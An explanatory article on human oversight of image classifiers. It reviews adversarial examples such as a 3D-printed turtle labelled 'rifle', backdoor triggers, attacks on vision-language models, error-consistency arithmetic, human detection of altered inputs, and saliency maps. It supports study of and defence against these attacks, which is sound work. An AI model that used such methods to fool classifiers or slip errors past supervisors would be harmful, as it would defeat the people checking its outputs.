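# Whether human supervisors can recognize and diagnose inhuman machine misclassifications

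## Inhuman errors and the supervisor's task

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "truck" or "missile", to a picture or other sensor reading. Classifiers help doctors read scans, let cars react to street signs and pick out vehicles in drone footage. In much of this work, a human supervisor is responsible for catching the program's mistakes. The supervisor might have made some of these mistakes too, but others are so strange that no person would make them, because the program responds to patterns that people do not see or use. It is unclear whether a supervisor can catch these strange mistakes, and even less clear whether a supervisor can work out what caused them.

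### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a digital image as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current classifiers, turns this list step by step into a list of features, each a number that rises and falls with some pattern in the image. One feature might track how furry the picture looks, another a round outline, and many track patterns that have no name. In the last step, for each possible label, the network multiplies every feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the products to get a score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability.

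For the simplest case, with only two labels written as +1 and −1, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the last step in one line:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

Here x is the image, f(x) the value of a feature, w_f its weight, b a constant, and sgn returns the sign of the total. The formula is the same whether or not a person could see the pattern behind a feature. The list of labels is also fixed, so a classifier with no label for "meaningless pattern" will label such a pattern as some object, occasionally with a very high probability.

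### Humanlike and inhuman errors

A humanlike error is a wrong label on an input that people also find hard. If a classifier labels a blurred van "truck", a person might well make the same mistake. An inhuman error is a wrong label on an input that people easily label correctly, and it happens because the classifier responds to a feature that people do not see or use.

The best-known inhuman error is the classification of a plastic turtle as a rifle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) took a classifier that labels 78% of ordinary test photographs correctly and picked the label "rifle" at random. They then ran a computer search for a colouring of the turtle's shell and skin that would produce this label. At each step, the search rendered the turtle from new angles and distances and in new light, then adjusted the colours to raise the average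 probability of "rifle" over all these views, with a penalty for straying too far from the original look. The team 3D-printed the result and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, "turtle" in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled a print with the normal colouring "turtle" every time. When the team treated a baseball in the same way, the classifier labelled it "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

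An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered to cause a wrong label. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish two types. A fooling image looks like nothing familiar, yet the classifier labels it as an object. For example, it labels a set of slanted lines "baseball" or coloured static "armadillo". A perturbed image is an ordinary picture, slightly changed, such as a photograph of a daisy that the classifier labels "jaguar". The turtle is a three-dimensional version of a perturbed image.

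### Why classifiers make inhuman errors

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial images result from the way classifiers learn. Training adjusts a classifier's weights only to get more labels right, so any feature that helps can be used, not just the tails and ears a person would look for. If photographs of cats also share a faint pixel pattern that no person can see, the classifier will come to rely on that pattern too. For some years before this, researchers had tended to treat adversarial images as anomalies caused by statistical accidents in the training data or by the sheer number of pixels.

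They made the idea exact with two conditions. A feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the true label y:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the least favourable small change δ that anyone could make to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary photographs, but a change too slight for people to notice can make it predict the wrong label.

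In the experiment behind the proposal, the team took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew a new label at random for every training picture. They altered each picture very slightly, until a standard classifier's output matched the new label, and filed it under that label. To a person the new collection looks randomly labelled, with dogs under "ship" and ships under "frog". They then trained a fresh classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the fresh classifier must have learned chiefly from changes that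 people could not see. What it learned also worked on ordinary photographs, which means that the imperceptible patterns are regularities in real pictures and not just noise in one program.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a classifier relies on such features, no explanation of its output can be both faithful to the program and meaningful to a person. An explanation in terms of ears and tails would leave out part of what produced the label.

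Later work has qualified this account in two ways. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are less alien than they sound. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, showed that some adversarial images exploit no predictive pattern, only a blind spot in one network's weights. They trained more copies of the same network from different random starting points and checked whether each image misled the copies too. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the images that had misled only the original network regained their correct label, against fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial images. A new camera angle might therefore correct a blind-spot error, but it would probably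 do little against an error that comes from a pattern every similar network has learned.

### Whether current models still make them

The newer systems also make such errors. Most are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 described slightly altered pictures as showing something else in 77% of cases, Gemini 3.1 in 81% and Claude 4.6 in 82%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

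Models also make inhuman errors on pictures that nobody has tampered with. For *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 85 visual puzzles that a person can solve by looking for a few seconds, such as counting the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph or following a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. When the team let models write and run their own image-analysis code, scores rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. The team designed the puzzles so that one verbal summary of the picture would never be enough to solve them. The results show that a model can be excellent at most things and still fail at tasks people find easy. Because the answers are counts or routes rather than names of objects, the results don't indicate how often a model would mistake a van for a tank.

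### Recognizing, guessing and diagnosing

Studies of people and machine errors often run together three abilities:

- Recognizing an error is telling that a label is wrong without having been told so.
- Guessing the label is naming the machine's wrong answer once someone has said that there is one.
- Diagnosing an error is working out what in the input or the model produced the wrong label.

Somebody who sees the turtle labelled "rifle" recognizes the error at once but still doesn't know why the classifier produced that label, since the cause is a colouring that a computer worked out for that one classifier. Guessing the machine's label is a different task from either recognizing an error or explaining it. In experiments described in the next section, Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to pick its label from a set of options. The participants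 did better than chance, but unlike a supervisor, they didn't have to notice for themselves that anything was wrong.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made a similar distinction for sound. They studied recordings that a speech-recognition program transcribes as commands and that people reportedly hear as noise. They point out that a phone's owner who can tell that a hidden command has just played could switch the phone off without knowing what the command was. Recognition is therefore enough to stop a single action. Diagnosis matters for later decisions, because a supervisor who knows why the machine labeled one turtle a rifle can judge whether to distrust its label for the next turtle, or for everything the camera sees that day.

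A supervisor can sometimes recognize an error without being able to see its cause. The turtle's colouring means nothing to a person, but the mistake is plain to anyone who can see the turtle. A supervisor who had only a map symbol marked "rifle", and no photograph, could not see the mistake. The cause can also be visible when the error is not. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle's vision system misjudge how far away an obstacle is. Anyone can see the stripes, but a supervisor who has only the computed distance to go on cannot see that it is wrong.

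### How many errors a person could catch

How far a supervisor's own eyesight would help depends on whether person and machine go wrong on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. Let a person and a machine label the same items, with accuracies p₁ and p₂. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two observers whose errors had nothing to do with each other would still overlap by chance on a share

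$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

At κ = 1 the two fail on exactly the same items, and at κ = 0 their errors coincide only by luck.

If the machine and the person are each right 90% of the time, then c_exp = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. At κ = 0.5, the observed overlap is 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.91. That leaves 9 items in 100 that only one of them gets right. The machine is wrong on half of these and the person on the other half.

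| Per 100 items | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Only the person right | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

The machine makes 10 errors in every column. A person who looks at each item could catch 9 of them at κ = 0, 4.5 at κ = 0.5 and none at κ = 1. When the person and the machine have the same accuracy p, the person could catch a share p(1 − κ) of the machine's errors. So, at least in principle, a supervisor could catch more of a machine's errors when they are less humanlike.

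Geirhos and colleagues measured κ on pictures that gave the shape of one object the surface texture of another. It averaged 0.33 between pairs of people, but was only 0.07, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Networks agreed far more with each other, with κ reaching 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. This is a reason not to use a second network as the checker, and newer models look no better at checking each other. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks and found that where five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same cause.

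Recent figures for people and machines are higher. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models trained on data from across the web. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 vision-language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people who answered the same questions about pictures. The best match between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4, while one person matched the majority of the others at 0.63. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, on distorted photographs, people's errors resembled each other's more than models' errors resembled people's. Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, but if machine errors are becoming more humanlike, supervisors will be able to catch a smaller share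 of them.

In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between two people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 depending on the pair, so two supervisors may well miss different things. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy nears 100%, its κ with people necessarily falls toward 0, so a low κ for a nearly perfect model is weak evidence that its few errors are strange.

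Unequal accuracy causes more trouble in practice. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people scored 81.0% under the best viewing conditions and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%. If a person and a machine had those accuracies and their errors were unrelated, then out of 100 two-choice questions the person would be right on about 5 of the machine's 6.5 errors but wrong on about 18 questions that the machine got right. A supervisor who overruled the machine at every disagreement would therefore do more harm than good. At κ = 0.4 the ratio is worse, because the supervisor would correct fewer than 1 error and spoil about 13 right answers. Overruling is safe only where the supervisor has good reason to be sure, as with the turtle.

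### In the loop and on the loop

This arithmetic assumes that the supervisor looks at the item and judges it independently. Whether that happens depends on the arrangement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, so an error gets through when the person wrongly approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so an error gets through when the person does nothing, and they often have little time to decide.

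People judge pictures more accurately when they have more time. When Kang and colleagues showed a picture for 80 milliseconds and asked the question afterwards, people's accuracy was 66.9%. It rose to 81.0% when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition, but only 6 did in the second. Few supervisors work in fractions of a second, but the gap gives some idea of how much accuracy they lose when they only glance at an image.

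The other threat to independent judgment is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The design of the experiments on error consistency excludes this bias, because participants answered without seeing the machine's label, whereas a supervisor usually sees the label first.

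## Guessing what a fooled machine saw

The main evidence that people can make sense of inhuman errors comes from eight online experiments that Zhou and Firestone ran with about 1,800 participants. They told participants that a machine can name what is in a picture but sometimes "gives surprising answers", and that the experiment contained the pictures behind those answers. Participants had to guess what the machine had answered.

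The pictures came from published attacks on classifiers and formed five sets:

- 48 fooling images made of shapes and textures
- 8 fooling images that look like coloured television static
- 100 handwritten digits with some altered pixels
- 22 photographs with a small patch of noise near one corner
- 106 computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture, made by the method behind the turtle

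The creators of these images had tried only to fool a classifier and had given no thought to how people would see them.

### The eight experiments

In the first experiment, participants saw the 48 shape-and-texture images one at a time, with two labels under each. One label came from AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and the other belonged to a different image in the set. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all participants (98%) scored above 50%, and most picked AlexNet's label for 45 of the 48 images.

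A random alternative makes the task fairly easy, because someone looking at a golden blob can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" by colour alone. The second experiment therefore paired AlexNet's top label with its second choice, for example "bagel" with "pretzel". Participants still beat chance, but by less. Two more experiments showed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer as before, while another answered "What is this?", and the two groups did about equally well.

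Each of the other four experiments used one of the remaining sets of pictures. For the static, participants saw all eight images together and picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins for comparison, and they improved with practice. For the digits, they chose which wrong digit the machine had read. For the photographs and the rendered objects, they again chose between the machine's label and a random one, with example pictures of both. For example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a subway train "milk can" and a rendered orange "power drill".

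Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate mean agreement, the share of pictures on which the average participant picked the machine's label. The table gives both measures. Its last column corrects mean agreement for guessing, as error consistency does: (mean agreement − chance) / (100% − chance).

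| Pictures and options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Shapes, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Shapes, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Shapes, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
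| Static, 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits, 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noise patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Rendered objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

### How 90% and 10% describe the same answers

In the "What is this?" experiment, 90% of participants did better than chance, yet only 10% of their answers matched the machine's. Both figures can hold because a person guessing blindly with 48 pictures and 48 labels will get one match on average, so two matches are enough to beat chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match as above chance.

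To show how low this bar is, Dujmović and colleagues imagined participants wearing blindfolds. The probability that such a person gets exactly k matches is

$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

Random guessing gives a 37.2% chance of exactly one match and about a 26.4% chance of two or more. Adding half of the first figure to the second gives 45%, so nearly half of a group guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. By the same formula, if every participant had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each picture, about 98% would count. The real participants averaged just under five matches out of 48, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

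The 90% figure shows that human and machine labelling clearly have something in common, which is what Zhou and Firestone wanted to find out. But a supervisor usually works alone, and the 10% figure is a better guide to how often one person would name the machine's answer. The participants did better as a group than individually. For 63% of the pictures, the machine's label was among their five most common choices, compared with about 10% by chance.

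### Guessing among similar labels

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used broad features such as colour and curvature to rule out unlikely labels, then guessed among the rest. The answers to individual pictures fit this idea. A few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like their label. But for three quarters of the pictures, people's most common choice was not the machine's label.

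The researchers tested the idea with 200 new participants and ten of the original pictures. One group chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The other group chose between the machine's label and three that shared some visible feature with the picture, and picked the machine's label only 28.5% of the time. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano", for example, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier had been more than 99% confident in each of its labels, even though all of those alternatives were among its 1,000 options.

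Four more experiments showed how much the result depends on the choice of pictures:

- The attack that produced the shapes had made five pictures for each label. When the team used the picture that looked most like its label, people did well above chance. When they used the one that looked least like it, people did worse than chance, although the classifier was equally confident about both.
- With ten options, people matched the machine on 26% of fooling images made for classifiers of everyday objects, but hardly beat chance on those made for classifiers of digits.
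- The team made new static images and asked people to pick the one of three that matched a label. People performed at chance, and no single image did significantly better.
- Some pictures received the same confident label from at least nine of ten different networks. People still beat chance against random alternatives but fell below it against similar-looking ones.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that people probably couldn't name the machine's label without a list of options, but pointed out that real situations often supply one. For example, someone who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that the machine must have read some other number. In their own digit experiment, the closest test of this argument, a short list of possible errors did not help much, as people picked the right digit 16% of the time, against 11% by chance.

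### The knowable-noise conjecture

From their results, Zhou and Firestone drew a general prediction, which they called the "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that people will tend to see a resemblance between an adversarial image and its wrong label when three conditions hold:

- the noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye;
- the image keeps its effect when conditions change, and also misleads other systems;
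- the system under attack recognizes ordinary pictures about as well as people do.

If this is right, attackers face a trade-off, because the attacks most likely to work in the real world would also be the ones people can decipher. The pictures that misled nine or ten networks are a partial test of this conjecture. They were plainly visible and fooled many systems, but whether people saw the resemblance depended on which other labels they were offered. The conjecture doesn't specify what the wrong label should be compared with, so this result neither confirms nor refutes it.

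The conjecture leaves out images that are changed slightly at every pixel. In the best-known example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon there, even with only two labels to choose from. They thought such images mattered less in practice, because slightly rotating or resizing them usually restores the right label. But in an experiment by Crawford and colleagues, such changes rarely corrected the labels of ordinary adversarial images, so this argument is now less reassuring.

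They also argued that people may miss these patterns only because of the limits of human eyesight, rather than because people and machines disagree about what a gibbon looks like. Some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because classifiers also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and anybody can see those changes. The dispute matters for theories of vision, but either way, supervisors can't use a pattern they can't see.

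People are slightly sensitive to faint patterns, however. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to contain a cat. The changes were at most 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and people could look for as long as they liked. Their choices leaned towards the version that the classifier rated as more cat-like, but only by about 3 to 7 percentage points. This effect is far too weak for anyone to work out the classifier's label for a single picture.

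The newest related experiment, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), used four classifiers that should, if anything, be more humanlike. Their developers had trained them on altered images so that small changes would no longer affect the label. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a selection of the 1,008 pictures.

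People largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each classifier's label predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and the result was similar for pictures on which everyone agreed. The average for the four classifiers had to be close to 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one classifier in a pair, they disagreed with the other. One classifier could still have predicted people's choices much better than the others, but none did.

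Seventeen other hardened classifiers, which the team had not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Many of the strange labels were therefore specific to the classifier that the search had targeted. The conjecture covers only images that mislead several systems, so it could still be true. But it is of little help to a supervisor, who usually has to deal with one particular system's mistakes.

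### Noticing that an input is unusual

Zhou and Firestone did not test whether people can recognize an error, because their participants knew that the answers were surprising and saw no pictures that the machine had labelled correctly. A supervisor has to pick out the few wrong labels among many right ones. Being good at guessing the machine's answers might even make errors harder to notice, because a person who naturally thinks "bagel" when they see a picture has little reason to question a machine that labels it "bagel".

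Several other studies come closer to the supervisor's task, because they asked people to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones or measured whether people noticed the changes. The match is still not exact, since a classifier can label an altered picture correctly and can also make inhuman errors on unaltered ones. But a person who notices an alteration at least has a reason to distrust the label.

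Harding, Rajivan and colleagues tested 600 people on handwritten digits in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*. Half saw digits with a limited number of altered pixels and read 94.2% of them correctly, compared with 96.8% of untouched digits. The other half saw digits with changes spread over the whole picture and read 82.7% correctly, compared with 97.8% of untouched digits. In an earlier test, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people also read about 95% of altered digits correctly.

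People got these high scores even though they could see at least some of the changes. Harding and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar an altered digit was to the original. For digits with a limited number of altered pixels, the ratings fell steadily as the amount of change grew. However, the participants had both versions in front of them, and the team never asked whether a digit looked like an attack.

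Lepori and Firestone asked a question of this kind about sound. They turned 54 well-known phrases into the noise-like recordings mentioned earlier and played each clip both forwards and backwards. Listeners who heard the two versions as a pair picked the one with hidden speech 70.6% of the time. When they heard one clip at a time, which is closer to real life, they were right 62.2% of the time. Chance was 50% in both cases. They missed 37% of the hidden messages and reported speech in 38.5% of the reversed clips. They also knew that about half of the clips contained a message, which a phone's owner would not know.

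Whether people notice that a photograph has been altered depends largely on how strong the change is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been altered. Participants caught more than 80% of the pictures in which pixels could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and more than half of those with changes of up to 4. They almost always missed changes of a single step, which still cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. An attacker who can feed pictures directly into such a system therefore doesn't need to make a change that people would notice.

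Redgrave and Czajka add that when the changes are strong, even untrained operators can usually identify the cause of the failure. This is true only in a limited sense, because an operator who notices the noise can tell that something has interfered with the picture, but not why it produced that particular wrong label.

Some attacks change a picture's colours or textures, or redraw parts of it, instead of adding noise. Whether people notice these changes depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw an original photograph and its altered version side by side for three seconds and had to pick the real one. They wrongly chose the recoloured version 47.6% of the time and the retextured version 43.3% of the time, so they could barely tell the altered photographs from the originals.

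*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested the same recolouring attack and five others, and reached a different result. In the study, 346 people rated single photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counted as invisible if its pictures scored, on average, within 0.2 points of untouched photographs, and none of the six met this standard. The team screened out people who were colour-blind or inattentive, and attacked a hardened classifier, which may have required larger changes to the photographs. Participants were also unsure about real photographs, which averaged only 0.92 in the first experiment. People noticed a difference on average, but this does not show that they could reliably pick out each altered picture.

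*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison, with 20 kinds of attack and 1,526 completed questionnaires, most from advanced computer science students. In some attacks, the attacker tampers with the classifier beforehand so that a particular mark, such as a small square, triggers a wrong label. One group of participants compared each suspect picture with its original, another saw three ordinary pictures from the same collection for reference, and a third had nothing to compare it with.

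| What people could compare with | Altered pictures flagged | Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three ordinary pictures from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

People spotted about nine in ten pictures with an added patch, whether or not they could see the originals. Another attack applied an Instagram-style photo filter. People flagged 98.6% of these pictures when they saw them next to the originals, but only 33% to 39% without them, presumably because filtered photographs look normal. Supervisors usually have no original to compare with, since a camera feed doesn't come with a clean copy.

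False alarms are the bigger problem when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 pictures were altered, a supervisor who had nothing to compare them with and performed like the students would catch about 7 of the 10 but also flag about 2,370 ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues found a false alarm rate under 5.5% for larger, clearer photographs, but that could still mean up to 550 false alarms. The questionnaire had also told the students to look for attacks, so a supervisor who rarely sees an altered picture would probably flag fewer ordinary pictures and miss more altered ones.

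## Diagnosing a photo classifier's mistakes with saliency maps

Someone who notices noise in a photograph still doesn't know why the classifier labelled it "jaguar" and not "teapot". The usual tool for investigating this is a saliency map, an overlay marking the areas of the photograph that contributed most to the label. If a classifier labels a cow "boat" and the map marks the water behind the cow, this suggests that the water led to the mistake. In user studies, saliency maps have helped people answer some questions about a classifier's mistakes, made no difference on others, and sometimes made people's answers worse.

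### How Grad-CAM makes a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the most widely used method, which works on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks first turn a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid holds the values of one feature, such as furriness, in different parts of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of grids, where the features are complex enough to respond to parts of objects and the grids still record where those parts are.

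The method takes a picture and a label c, usually the one the classifier chose, and goes through these steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and record every feature map A^k, along with the label's score y^c before its conversion into a probability.
2. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
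3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map. This gives the feature a single weight for the label:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

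5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colour the high values.

For example, suppose the label is "rifle" and the network has only two features on a grid of four cells. The gradients for the first feature are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for the second are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.5 × feature 1 − 0.2 × feature 2 | Saliency map |
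|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map would glow at the top left, more faintly at the bottom left, and nowhere else. It would look the same whether feature 1 responded to a long dark barrel or to a pixel pattern that no person can see, because the sum in step 4 merges all the features in a cell into one number. The map shows where the evidence for "rifle" was, but not what it was. It also omits evidence against the label. The top right cell lowered the score and the bottom right cell had no effect on it, yet both appear as zero.

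A saliency map might highlight the shell of the turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle". A supervisor could then rule out the background, but could not tell from the map whether the shell's outline or its colouring caused the mistake.

Selvaraju and colleagues also noted that their maps, which had only 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used, could easily locate a cat but left unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They suggested multiplying the map by the output of a more detailed method, which brings out stripes, pointed ears and eyes. The result can help show what the classifier relied on, provided it is something a person can name.

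### Guessing the wrong label with and without maps

If a saliency map explains an error, people who see it should be better at working out what the error was. Shen and Huang (2020) tested this in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* with 150 online workers and photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. Each worker saw a photograph and its correct label, was told that the classifier had mislabelled it, and tried to pick the classifier's answer from five options. The other four options came at random from the classifier's 1,000 labels.

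Some workers also saw five saliency maps. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of a picture. The other three came from a method that blacks out all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture.

In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 81% of the time without maps and 73% of the time with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and the set without maps contained more of the easiest errors. With the same mix of errors in both sets, the gap would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 8. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

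Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their probable cause. The table shows the share of right answers for each.

| Probable cause of the error | First experiment: no maps | First experiment: maps | Second experiment: no maps | Second experiment: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| Classifier labelled another object in the picture | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
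| Object looks like something else | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
| Classifier relied on the surroundings | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself doubtful | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All errors | 81% | 73% | 73% | 63% |

Maps significantly lowered accuracy for lookalikes and for errors caused by the surroundings. The small gains in the first two rows could be due to chance.

The lookalikes are fairly humanlike errors, and people guessed them well without help. Errors caused by the surroundings are closer to inhuman ones. For example, the classifier labelled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in it. Workers with maps did worst on these errors, even though a map should be most useful here because it can show that the evidence lay outside the object. This may be because a person who sees the whole bathroom can guess "shower curtain" from the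 setting, while a mask that blacks out most of the room draws attention away from it. The category is small, with only 18 photographs in the second experiment, but the drop in performance was about as large in both experiments.

Shen and Huang offered several other explanations. The maps may not reflect the network well enough, particularly on pictures it misclassifies, or heatmaps may be a poor way to show this kind of information. Showing five maps at once may have confused people, so a single well-chosen map might have done less harm.

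### People expect the classifier to agree with them

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) found that saliency maps do help, at least when people have to predict whether a classifier will make a mistake. The researchers assumed that people expect a machine to see what they see. They showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels, one of them correct, a classifier had given each photograph. The classifier had labelled only 30 of the photographs correctly, but people without maps chose the correct label 73% of the time.

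The theory treats a saliency map as evidence that can change this expectation. A person starts with a belief P(c | x) about how likely the classifier is to choose label c for picture x. They then compare the map e with the areas they themselves would have marked to justify each label, and update their belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

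The term p(e | c, x) is larger when the map looks more like the person's own:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim})\big]$$

Here sim is the similarity between the two maps, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the term shrinks as they diverge.

Suppose somebody sees a picture of a toaster and is 80% sure that the classifier said "toaster" rather than "quill". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.3 to the area they would mark for "toaster" and 0.7 to the area they would mark for "quill". With λ = 5, the map favors "quill" by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so the person's belief that the classifier said "quill" rises from 20% to about 65%.

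To test the theory, the team asked other participants to mark the areas they considered important for each label. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly (0.86) with the answers of people who had seen the maps. Maps made people's predictions 14 percentage points more accurate on photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, but about 3 points less accurate on those it had labelled correctly. The effect also varied a lot between photographs, and people did worse with a map on 33 of the 89.

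If people read maps this way, maps will expose errors only when the classifier used an unexpected part of the picture. The turtle's misleading colouring covers the turtle itself, the same area a person would mark for "turtle". A map that marked this area would make a supervisor more confident that the classifier had identified a turtle.

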